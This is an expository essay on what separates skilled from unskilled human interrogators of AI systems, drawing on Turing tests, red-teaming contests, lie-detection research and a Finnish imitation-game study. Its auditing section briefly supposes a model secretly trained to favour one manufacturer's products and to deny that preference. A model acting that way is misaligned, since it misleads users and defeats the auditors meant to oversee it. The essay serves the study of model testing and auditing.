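# What Separates Skilled from Unskilled Human Interrogators of AI Systems

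## What it means to interrogate an AI system

Interrogating an AI system means questioning it to learn something it may not show unprompted. A psychologist tests whether volunteers can tell a chat program from a person. A software company pays testers to coax its new model into giving advice it should refuse to give. An auditor suspects that a model has a habit its makers never disclosed or never noticed. All of them work mostly by typing messages and reading the replies. The systems are now nearly always large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it and can therefore converse on almost any subject.

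Some people seem much better than others at interrogating AI systems, and researchers disagree about why. The disagreement matters because when a tester finds nothing wrong with a model, whoever decides on its release needs to know whether the model was sound or the tester was unskilled.

### Three tasks

The oldest task is identifying whether the other party is a human or a machine. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) drew on an experiment in which students exchanged messages for up to five minutes with a witness, the usual term for whoever or whatever answers the questions, and then gave a verdict, a level of confidence and a reason. One student judged a human witness to be an AI with 100% confidence, giving as reasons that the answers were "too robotic" and that nobody brings chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving. Another verdict, just as certain, was that GPT-4o, an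 OpenAI model, was human because it wrote "hbu" and "prob". The model had been given a persona prompt, which tells it to play a particular human character, in this case one who writes casually and misspells words.

An identification is successful when the verdict matches the ground truth, the known right answer. The experimenters know that answer from the start and could reveal it after every conversation, but they may have reasons not to. In another part of the same study, 50 people each read 50 finished conversations and gave a verdict on every one before getting any feedback.

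Eliciting means getting a model to err or to break a rule. Practitioners call the organised form red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the weakness. DEF CON, a yearly hackers' convention, held a red-teaming contest in 2024. According to CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the contestants all worked on a single model, and the organisers counted as a flaw any behaviour that significantly violated its model card, the document that sets out how the model and its safeguards should behave. Agreeing with a blatantly bigoted statement or giving instructions for a crime could qualify. Because a language model may answer the same message differently each time, contestants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad output, not just that it had done so once.

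Eliciting gives an interrogator the fastest feedback of any of the tasks, because the model replies within seconds. Deciding whether the reply counts as a failure can take longer. At DEF CON, a team of human judges worked the whole weekend to evaluate every report by hand, and CSET noted that what counts as a failure or a harm is often still subjective. A reproducible failure proves that a weakness exists, but a day without finding one is little evidence that the model has none.

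In auditing, the interrogator looks for something hidden without knowing what it is. Suppose a developer trains a model to favour one manufacturer's products whenever users ask for advice, and also trains it to deny having any such preference. The auditor succeeds by describing that behaviour correctly. In an auditing game, investigators try to discover a behaviour that others have secretly trained into a model, and the organisers can reveal the answer at the end. For a model in ordinary use, there may be nobody who knows the answer. An auditor who wrongly reports that such a model has no hidden behaviour may not discover the mistake for months, or ever.

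### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) introduced the identifying task in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as a game for three players. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit apart and type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. The interrogator must decide which is the man and which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as with the man and woman. He meant this to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to deserve discussion.

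Turing also predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play so well that an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He made no prediction about the best interrogators, so his forecast could come true even if a few people were almost never fooled.

*What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, recounts a BBC discussion broadcast in 1952. Turing said the judge could ask "anything", and that the questions need not be real questions, any more than those in a law court are. The machine could use all sorts of tricks to appear more like a man. He thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

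Turing pointed out that people already played a version of the game with one witness instead of two. They called it a viva voce, or oral examination, and used it to discover whether a candidate understood something or had "learnt it parrot fashion". In his imagined example, the examiner asks a witness who has written a sonnet why the first line compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The witness replies that a spring day wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets the witness to agree that Mr Pickwick is a little reminiscent of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. A candidate might have memorised a reply to the first question, but memorising replies to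 the rest is much harder because each question depends on the previous answer.

### The parts of the skill

The examiner succeeds partly by following up, but an interrogator also has to choose good questions. A question is diagnostic if the answer would tend to differ between the two possibilities under test. How much it can reveal depends on what the other side has prepared for. One of Turing's specimen questions is a request to add 34957 to 70764, which a computer should do quickly and exactly, and a person slowly and with some risk of error. But Turing recognized that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, calculated to confuse the interrogator. A question that works this year may therefore be useless the next, once machines have been prepared for it.

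The interrogator must also interpret the answer. In Turing's example, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering an addition problem with 105621. The correct sum is 105721, but Turing does not mention the error. An interrogator has to do the addition to notice it, and must then decide whether a person forgot to carry a digit or a program imitated that mistake.

Choosing questions and reading answers need not be done by the same person, so it helps to reserve the word "judge" for whoever gives the verdict. Rathi and colleagues deliberately separated the two roles. Students who conducted their own conversations were right 64% of the time, and judges who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. This may mean that asking questions matters less than Turing supposed. But the researchers also allow that the students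 may not have taken full advantage of their freedom to ask, and neither group did well enough to rule that out.

The last part of the skill is knowing when the evidence is too weak for a verdict. Turing's game doesn't let the interrogator abstain, and most modern versions add a confidence rating rather than an option to abstain. The two verdicts about guacamole and texting slang were misreadings, but giving each one 100% confidence was a separate mistake, and arguably a worse one when somebody acts on the verdict. The same mistake in eliciting would be reporting a flaw after a single odd reply, and in auditing it would be inferring a model's hidden purpose from two or three suggestive answers.

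### Keeping score

Suppose an interrogator's job is to raise the alarm at machines. Calling an AI witness an AI is a hit, and calling a human witness an AI is a false alarm. The students in the experiment had a hit rate of 60%. They recognised 71% of the humans as human, so their false-alarm rate was 29%. Overall accuracy mixes the two in proportion to the witnesses they met:

accuracy = (share of AI witnesses × hit rate) + (share of human witnesses × (1 − false-alarm rate))

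Of the 616 conversations, 395 (64%) had an AI witness, so overall accuracy was 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.71, or about 64%. Tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 50%, but a student who answered "AI" every time would also have scored 64%, with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

Chance level is the score that someone could get with no ability to tell the possibilities apart, and it is not always 50%. The imbalance was even larger in an earlier public experiment, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), where only 793 of the 4,730 games analysed had human witnesses. Always answering "AI" there would have been right about 83% of the time. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate corrects for this. Someone who always answers "AI" then scores zero, and the students score 31 points, which shows that they could tell humans from machines to some extent,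 though not well. Turing's three-player design avoids the problem because one of the two witnesses is always the machine and the interrogator has to pick, so guessing yields 50% regardless of the guesser's habits.

Eliciting and auditing have no such natural baseline. A fair score for eliciting would have to account for how often the model misbehaves when nobody is trying to make it, and how many attempts the interrogator had. In auditing, there are countless possible hidden behaviours, so a single blind guess will nearly always be wrong. But a list of twenty suspicions may include the right one by luck, and a scoring rule that ignores the other nineteen rewards false alarms.

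### ELIZA

The best-known early case of people misreading a machine is ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a pattern that went with that word, and reassembled the pieces with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could match "you" and "me", keep the words between them, and produce "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or went back to something from earlier in the conversation.

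The most famous set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients mainly by reflecting their own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose the role because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the doctor has some purpose in asking, not that the doctor has never heard of boats. This assumption leads the patient to credit the program with intelligence it lacks.

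Weizenbaum wrote in *ELIZA* that some subjects had been very hard to convince that the program was not human, though he gave no count. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) added that his secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, asked him to leave the room a few sentences into her own conversation with it. Her reaction is an example of what later writers named the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute understanding and intelligence to computer programs that do not have them. This differs from mistaking a program for a person, although one may well lead to the other. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote Weizenbaum's later verdict that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

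These stories need careful handling as evidence about interrogators. Berry and Ciston compared versions of the famous sample dialogue and found signs that Weizenbaum had tidied it up before publication, possibly combining several conversations. His users were also hardly interrogating the program. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation with a machine, not as a chatbot. First-time users were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and never to leave the patient's role. Weizenbaum observed that when they did leave it, the replies deteriorated remarkably quickly, so the illusion depended on users not testing it. Even so, testing did not always dispel it. Jones and Bergen found that decades later, interrogators whose whole job was to spot the machine still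 took ELIZA for human in 22% of their games with it.

Weizenbaum wrote that keeping a conversation going proves little, and that the real test is whether the other party can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. He also thought that a program's magic "crumbles away" once somebody explains its workings in plain language. The first remark implies that an interrogator's advantage lies in the questions asked, and the second that it lies in knowledge of the machine. People who study or practise interrogation today still disagree on this point, among others.

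There are four main answers to what separates skilled interrogators from the rest. The first is that they ask better questions, ones that a human and a machine, or an honest model and a lying one, would tend to answer differently. The second is that they understand how developers build and train these systems, so they can guess where a weakness lies and what a strange reply means. The third is that they keep experimenting and adjusting their approach far longer than other people would, until they have a feel for the system that they could not have got from a book. The fourth is that success depends less on the person than on their access and tools, such as whether they can inspect the model's inner workings or training data, or run software that asks thousands of questions in the time a human needs to ask one.

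## The view that skill lies in asking diagnostic questions

The best evidence that questions matter comes from research on people who question other people. Psychologists have studied lie detection for decades, mostly in experiments where the judge can't ask questions. One group of students lies or tells the truth on camera, and another group watches the tapes and judges who is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged strangers without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, only 4 points above chance.

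The judges behind that average leaned towards belief, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Their hit rate for lies was therefore 47%, and their false-alarm rate, the share of truth-tellers they called liars, was 39%, a difference of 8 points. The difference was 31 points for the students in Rathi and colleagues' Turing test, who were hardly experts.

### Why watching tells so little

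Timothy Levine, a communication researcher who has studied deception for more than thirty years, offers two reasons. The first, explained in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, is that people believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion, and usually don't even consider that it might be a lie. Levine does not regard this as a defect, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation could hardly work if everyone checked everything. But the habit leaves people open to the occasional liar. In his first experiment, even participants whose suspicions he had raised still leaned towards belief.

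The other reason is that demeanor misleads. Levine uses the term for the overall impression, such as confidence or friendliness, that many small behaviours create together. His *Deception and Deception Detection* reports that how honest people seem has little to do with how honest they are. He thinks judges beat chance only because a few people lie so badly that they give themselves away. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) notes that an honest autistic person may come across as deceptive. It also notes that Levine himself has no visual memory, so he can't describe in visual detail something he really saw. An interviewer who treats missing detail as a sign of lying would misjudge him.

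Bond and DePaulo were less dismissive of human judges. They calculated that 54% accuracy corresponds to a difference of about 0.40 standard deviations between truths and lies, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists have meta-analyzed. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, reply that an effect can be respectable in theoretical work and still be useless to a police officer who needs to know whether a particular suspect is lying. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, which is a problem for innocent suspects because they have every reason to want to be believed.

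Judges mostly don't do much better when somebody asks questions. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers who see a person answer questions believe that person more but get no better at telling truth from lies. In *Active Deception Detection*, Levine (2014) concluded that merely interacting with people or asking them questions works about as well as watching them. This may be why the questioners in Rathi and colleagues' experiment barely outperformed the people who only read transcripts. Being able to ask questions helps little if the questioner doesn't know what to ask, so the claim that skill lies in questioning has to be about which questions the interrogator chooses.

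### How much an answer can reveal

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a particular answer to a diagnostic question points to lying:

likelihood ratio = share of liars who give this answer ÷ share of truth-tellers who give it

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns the ratio into a verdict. The interrogator expresses the suspicion as odds and multiplies:

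odds of lying after the answer = odds of lying before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an interrogator starts from even odds that the subject is lying, and asks a question to which 60% of liars and 50% of truth-tellers would give a suspicious answer. Liars are 1.2 times as likely to give that answer, so hearing it raises the probability of lying from 50% to about 55%. A second question, also asked from even odds, would draw a suspicious answer from 80% of liars but only 10% of truth-tellers. The ratio is now 8, and the answer raises the probability to about 89%. The second question is also more useful when the subject doesn't give the suspicious answer. Only 20% of liars avoid it, compared with 90% of truth-tellers, so the probability of lying falls to about 18%.

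Human intuition is about as diagnostic as the weaker of those questions. Bond and DePaulo's judges called about 47% of liars and 39% of truth-tellers liars, again a ratio of about 1.2.

In principle, an interrogator could make up for weak questions by asking many of them. Twelve independent answers with a ratio of 1.2 each would together be stronger evidence than the single answer with a ratio of 8. But the answers are rarely independent. A witness who is nervous by temperament will sound nervous all twelve times, and an interrogator who counts each time as new evidence will end up very confident and quite possibly wrong.

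The starting odds matter too. If one witness in ten is lying, the odds of lying before the question are 1 to 9. Even the answer with a ratio of 8 raises them to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, so the witness is still slightly more likely to be honest.

Getting a high ratio can also mean missing nearly all lies. Brennen and Magnussen give figures for criteria-based content analysis, a checklist that experts use to score how credible a statement is. A threshold that catches 95% of lies also wrongly flags 75% of true statements, for a ratio of less than 1.3. A threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of true statements could have a ratio of nearly 9, but it catches fewer than 9% of lies.

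### What happens when the questions change

In *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine, Blair and Clare (2014) tested whether small changes in questioning could predictably raise or lower accuracy. In the first three of their six studies, useful questions brought both students and experienced judges above 70% accuracy. In the fourth and fifth, the answers made federal investigators less accurate but did not have this effect on students. The sixth compared three sets of questions, with judges who differed in experience, and accuracy ranged from 32% to 73%.

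Reversing every verdict in the group with 32% accuracy would have made 68% of them correct, so the answers did contain information, but the judges interpreted it backwards. In ScienceBlog's *Experts nearly perfect in determining truth in interrogations using active question methods*, Levine attributes this to bad questions, which can make honest people appear guilty. Students did not make the same mistake in the fourth and fifth studies, so the investigators' experience may have taught them to misread the answers. This complicates the view that skill lies entirely in asking questions, because a question's diagnostic value also depends on whether the person hearing the answer has the right idea of how an honest person would reply.

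### The cheating experiments

Professional interrogators who could ask whatever they liked achieved the most impressive scores. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), 33 students played a difficult quiz for cash prizes, each with a partner who seemed to be another student but worked for the researchers. The experimenter left the room, which gave each pair a chance to look at the answer sheet, and four students cheated.

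Participants in laboratory studies often lie because they are told to, a weakness this design avoids. In *NSF Truth and Lie Video Collection*, which describes recordings from the same kind of game, Levine points out that the students chose whether to cheat and whether to lie about it. They had something to lose, since universities can punish cheating. The researchers still knew for certain who was lying.

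An expert interrogator, who also trained police and soldiers, then interviewed every student for about four minutes. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that the expert asked how the students had known the answers they got right and how somebody would cheat. The expert also told them that their partner would be interviewed next and asked what the partner would say. This question is harder for a cheater than for an honest student, because the cheater has to guess whether the partner will talk. The expert then threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad. All four cheaters confessed, none of the others did, and the expert was right about all 33 students.

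A perfect score is less remarkable here because declaring every student honest, without asking anything, would have been right 29 times out of 33, or 88% of the time. The second experiment is much stronger evidence. Five US federal agents, each with a different style of questioning, conducted 89 interviews that lasted between 3 and 18 minutes. The student or the partner had cheated in 40 of the games, so declaring everybody honest would have been right only 55% of the time. The agents correctly judged whether anyone had cheated in 87 of the 89 interviews, or 97.8%. Three of them made no mistakes, and the least accurate scored 94.7%. They also correctly identified who had cheated, if anyone had, in 95.5% of the interviews.

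Levine and colleagues then showed tapes of the interviews to students who had no expertise. The 136 students who watched the first expert's interviews were right 79.1% of the time, and their most common score was 100%. Another 34 students watched a random sample of 36 of the agents' interviews and were right 93.6% of the time. Similar viewers get 54% in the usual experiments, where they also have no control over the conversation. These students did well because the interviewers had asked questions that drew out revealing answers. The students who watched the agents' interviews scored only about four points below the agents, but they should have done far worse if the agents' advantage had been a trained ability to spot liars.

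Many of the interviews the students watched, though, included confessions. Jarrett reports that the agents obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating and none in the 49 games without any. A viewer who believed every confession and every denial would therefore have been right 83 times out of 89, or 93%, which is almost exactly what the students scored. The agents did slightly better, so they must have seen through some denials, but most of their skill seems to have been in getting cheaters to confess. That is still a skill in asking questions, but it requires a witness who has done something, knows it, and can be brought to say so. Whether a language model is such a witness is a separate question.

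Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015), in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*, rejected the conclusion that the experiments demonstrated expertise, arguing that the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly. Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, replied that high accuracy is possible when what people say is diagnostic and the interrogator may actively seek honest confessions, and that real life often meets both conditions. This reply supports the claim of high accuracy more than the claim of expertise. Settling the matter would require having untrained people conduct the same interviews, which neither experiment did. The students' scores show that the questions worked, but not that it takes an expert to ask them. The experiments also included only six experts in all, too few to say much about experts in general.

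The critics also worried about false confessions. Telling suspects that an offence would be understandable may tempt innocent people to confess. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) have reviewed a large body of research on interrogation tactics that lead people to admit to crimes they did not commit. None of the students in the 78 games without cheating confessed falsely, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. The interviews were also short and about a quiz, and the students did not face prison if they confessed.

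### Holding back the evidence

Police officers usually know something about a case before they meet the suspect. In an interviewing method called the strategic use of evidence, they withhold those facts until the suspect has given an account that the facts can contradict. Suppose a coin has disappeared from a museum's storeroom. The door log shows that an assistant's pass opened the side entrance at 6.40 on Sunday evening, and a camera recorded the assistant outside the storeroom ten minutes later.

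An inexperienced investigator might begin by mentioning the log. The assistant replies, "Yes, I'd left my glasses on my desk." A thief could say this, and so could somebody who really had come back for their glasses. Mentioning the log gives a thief the information needed to make up a story that fits, so the answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (2016), a US government body that brings together interrogators and researchers, advises separating hard facts from inferences before a strategic interview. Here the log shows that the pass opened the door, but the investigator can only infer that its owner was carrying it. The investigator starts the interview by asking for a free account of the weekend, without mentioning any evidence. An innocent assistant will probably include the trip to fetch the glasses, while a thief will be inclined to leave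 it out and say something like "I was at home all Sunday."

The investigator then has the assistant go through the account again and asks specific questions to rule out other explanations, such as whether the assistant was near the museum at any time or whether anyone else ever uses the pass. The investigator reveals the evidence only after these questions, in stages from vague to precise. The investigator might first mention information that the assistant was in the area on Sunday, then the door log, and finally the camera with its exact time, asking for an explanation at each stage. An innocent assistant has no need to change the account, but a thief who first claimed to have stayed at home may now recall walking past the museum, then going in for a moment, then passing the storeroom on the way to the desk.

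The method exploits the different fears of liars and innocent suspects. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) explains that a liar fears the interviewer will find out what the liar knows, while an innocent suspect fears the interviewer won't find out or won't believe it. Liars therefore avoid or deny incriminating details, and truth-tellers tend to volunteer them. The order in which the interviewer discloses evidence matters because liars decide how much to conceal based on how much they think the interviewer already has. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (Luke and Granhag, 2023) describes an extension in which interviewers challenge each discrepancy to persuade suspects to be more forthcoming. This extension aims to obtain information as well as catch lies.

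The pooled effects are large for this field. A meta-analysis of eight studies, cited by Vrij and colleagues, found that liars and truth-tellers differed by 1.06 standard deviations in how far their statements agreed with the evidence. Brennen and Magnussen give a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 1.43 for this effect, and list a pooled effect of 1.72 (1.18 to 2.25) from a later analysis. If inconsistency followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the best single cut-off would classify about 70% of suspects correctly at an effect of 1.06. Interviewers can do better in particular experiments. Levine put accuracy at 85% when the questioner withheld evidence, according to Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), though this leaves open how readily people can learn to do it.

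There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The later analysis, Oleszkiewicz and Watson's *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), confirmed that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often when interviewers disclose it late or gradually than early. But Oleszkiewicz and Watson also found signs that small studies were inflating some of the effects, and they urged considerable caution about the size of the effects. Vrij and colleagues add that most of the research comes from a few laboratories, including that of their co-author Granhag. The experimenters also design their mock crimes so that the interviewer has the kind of evidence the method needs.

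### When the evidence is wrong

In a staged crime, the experimenter can ensure that the evidence is true. In the museum, a colleague might have borrowed the assistant's pass, or the camera's clock might be an hour slow. An honest assistant will then contradict the record as firmly as a thief would. Suppose that 80% of liars and 10% of truth-tellers contradict a correct record, as in the earlier example. If the record is wrong one time in ten, and every truth-teller contradicts a wrong one, the share of truth-tellers who contradict the record rises from 10% to 19%. If the assistant was equally likely to be lying or telling the truth beforehand, a contradiction then implies an 81% probability of lying instead of 89%.

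Evidence may be wrong more often than that. Van Beek, Bull and Chen (2021), in *When the Evidence Is Incorrect*, cite a registry of 398 wrongful convictions in the United Kingdom. Witness testimony was incorrect in 155 of these cases, and forensic evidence was false or misleading in 75. Because the registry covers only wrongful convictions, it does not give the error rate of evidence in general, but it shows that interviewers sometimes confront suspects with false information in good faith.

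Van Beek and colleagues studied what interviewers do when this happens. Fifty police interviewers, with an average of almost fifteen years' experience, questioned students about the theft of a teacher's smartphone. Some of the students had taken the phone, and others had only picked it up and dropped it. The evidence included a witness's false allegation, which the interviewers had no way of knowing was false. When the suspects disputed it, 11 interviewers actively took up the new information and 4 dismissed it. The other 35 responded neutrally, leaving it unclear whether they had taken the information in or what they would do about it.

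More experienced interviewers, and those with the full interview training, were less likely to take up the correction. A neutral response is not necessarily a mistake, since an interviewer may intend to check the claim later, and van Beek and colleagues did not test whether the interviewers' final conclusions were wrong. But the result casts some doubt on the idea that practice alone makes people better at questioning. An interrogator who confronts a suspect with a contradiction also has to ask whether the suspect or the record is mistaken, and most of these interviewers gave no sign of doing so. Brennen and Magnussen treat an inconsistency as a reason to investigate further, because innocent suspects produce them too.

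### When there is no evidence

The strategic use of evidence requires independent facts. Brennen and Magnussen note that it suits a long investigation of one suspect but not, for instance, the screening of airline passengers. Researchers have looked for questions that would work without such facts. Liars prepare answers to the questions they expect, so an interviewer can ask about something unexpected, such as how the suspect planned a trip instead of what happened on it. An interviewer can also ask for the story in reverse order, which should be harder for someone making it up.

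The gains have been smaller. In one meta-analysis that Vrij and colleagues describe, observers were right 60% of the time when the interviewer had used these techniques and 48% of the time when the interviewer hadn't. Observers who knew what to look for in the answers were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. Brennen and Magnussen report that Levine and two co-authors reanalysed an earlier set of these studies and found a much smaller benefit, and that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

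So the questions that best separate liars from truth-tellers are those whose answers an interviewer can check against something already known. Levine advises interviewers to "investigate first and then interview", because knowing the context helps them choose the right questions and understand the answers. The museum's investigator could ask the useful question about the pass only after reading the door log.

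## The view that skill lies in inside knowledge

The museum's investigator needed one fact about one evening, but other researchers think skill comes from broader knowledge. In their view, people who know a way of life from the inside can tell whether a witness shares it, because they know what to ask and how a real member would answer. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed the theory behind this view, partly from Collins's attempts to discuss physics.

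In the mid-1990s Collins, who is not a physicist, began spending long periods among the scientists behind LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument he had in 2000 with LIGO's director, Barry Barish. They disagreed about whether the team had learned enough from a 40-metre prototype about noise, the disturbances that can hide a signal. Barish said that the prototype had already reached the noise level LIGO required, and that the extra length of the full-size instruments would provide the remaining sensitivity.

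Collins replied by asking whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration that puts more light into the instrument. It had not, although LIGO would need it, and Barish agreed that adding it might introduce new noise. He thought that dealing with the noise would be hard work but not a fundamental problem, so Collins did not win the argument. But Collins had found a weak point in an expert's answer, which someone who had only read a clear explanation of the detector probably could not have done.

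### Talking like a member

Collins had acquired what he called interactional expertise, the ability to talk like a member of a group, gained by long conversation with its members. It does not include the ability to do what the members do. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), Collins argued that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but that an individual can learn the language without such a body. Collins and Evans conjecture that someone with enough interactional expertise could match a practitioner in any test that uses only language.

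If that is right, a judge who belongs to the group may still miss an impostor, because the impostor may have learned the talk too. To catch one, the judge must know more of what members know than the impostor has learned to talk about. Collins once played the impostor and passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, but the rules favoured him. The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove signs of personal style, and nobody asked who had supervised his doctorate. A judge who could ask anything would probably have caught him.

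Researchers in this tradition use Turing's game to compare groups of people. A judge from one group questions another member and an outsider pretending to be one. In an early experiment, blind people imitated sighted people more successfully than sighted people imitated blind people. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) suggests this is because blind people hear the sighted talk all their lives, while most sighted people have little contact with the blind.

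Arsal and colleagues then studied the judges. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a road at a junction, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. The 221 judges included blind people, sighted students, and sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. The researchers scored the judges with d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, regardless of which answer they tend to favour. A score of zero means the judge did no better than chance.

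Blind judges scored 0.94 at telling blind speakers from sighted pretenders, while the specialists scored 0.68 and the students 0.44. For a judge who favours neither answer, these scores correspond to being right about 68%, 63% and 59% of the time. At telling sighted speakers from blind pretenders, the students scored 0.67, while the blind judges' 0.24 was not distinguishable from chance. A general talent for spotting pretenders would have helped the same group in both tasks, so this is good evidence that being a member of the group helps. The evidence that contact alone helps is weaker, because the specialists' lead over the students in the first task was not statistically significant. The judges couldn't ask questions, so the experiment tested only how they read answers.

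### A Turing test in Finnish

If inside knowledge exposes impostors, it should be harder for a language model to pass among people whose language and culture are rare in its training data. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finland. They had several reasons to expect the judges to identify the model. Models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Finns also use AI a great deal. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew up in the country, found majority Finns hard to imitate.

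Thirty-six people completed the experiment online in May 2026. Each questioned two witnesses, one of them another participant and the other ChatGPT 5.2, while also answering someone else's questions. They could ask anything and had no time limit, but had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. After every pair of answers, they said which witness was human, how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 4, and why. The researchers described the experiment to the model, asked it to write its own persona prompt, and then added an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

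Imitation-game researchers score verdicts with the identification ratio, and count any verdict with the lowest confidence rating as undecided:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The identification ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and about 0 if the judges are guessing. In Finland, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. If the three undecided judges had chosen the wrong witness, it would have been (17 − 19) ÷ 36, or −0.06. Accuracy would be 17 out of 36 in both cases, so unlike the ratio, it doesn't distinguish an undecided judge from one who is confidently wrong.

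The model therefore passed, contrary to Segersven and Henttonen's preregistered prediction. Judges did no better in their 178 verdicts on single pairs of answers, with 66 correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided, for a ratio of −0.02. But with only 36 games, the final result is statistically compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right roughly twice as often as wrong.

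### Why everyday Finnish misled the judges

The judges' reasons are more informative than their overall score. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 verdicts by the main basis the judge gave for each:

| Basis for the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Linguistic cues, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
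| Knowledge of how language models behave | 24 | 0.29 |
| Bodily or sensory contact with the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on linguistic cues did significantly worse than chance. The most common cue was colloquial Finnish, which sixteen judges cited in 23 verdicts, always as a sign that the witness was human. Only 2 of those verdicts were correct, while 15 were incorrect and 6 undecided. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The first witness told the child not to stress about what others think, and the second recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge ignored the content and chose the first witness because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

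These judges knew everyday Finnish well. In earlier games between humans, language had been the most reliable basis for a verdict, because outsiders got the local style slightly wrong. But the judges wrongly expected the model to write like a textbook. The persona prompt told it to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, and it followed these instructions well enough that the more colloquial answer was usually the model's. Like one group in Levine, Blair and Clare's experiment, the judges drew the opposite conclusion from the one an informative cue supported.

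Knowledge of language models had the best ratio, which suggests that a judge needs to know the machine as well as the community, but the evidence is thin. The advantage over verdicts on other grounds rests on 24 verdicts and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Judges also chose their own strategies, so those who thought about how models behave may have been better judges for some other reason. The categories are somewhat uncertain too. The two researchers initially disagreed about 69 of the 178 verdicts, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This makes the smaller differences in the table less trustworthy, but it hardly weakens the finding about colloquial language, which depends on judges' explicit statements.

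Ordinary use of language models does not seem to correct the misconception either. Of the 66 people who registered for the study, 55 used them at least monthly, yet half of the judges based their first verdict on language.

### Climbers and friends

Members of a narrower community may ask better questions. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, ran a pilot study in which rock climbers could ask anything they thought would separate a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model was convincing in several areas, including climbing slang and facts, but not when it talked about bodily experience, such as fear on the rock.

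This result poses a problem for the theory of interactional expertise, which holds that a person can learn to talk about a practice without the body needed to do it. Collins replies that learning to talk this way requires socialisation, and that computers cannot be socialised. More simply, GPT-4 may not yet have been fluent enough. In the Finnish study, which used a newer model, verdicts based on bodily and sensory experience were no more accurate than guesses. But there were only 14 such verdicts, and the judges asked about life in general, not about a sport that takes years to learn. The two studies therefore can't show whether the climbers' advantage came from their specialised knowledge or from facing an older model.

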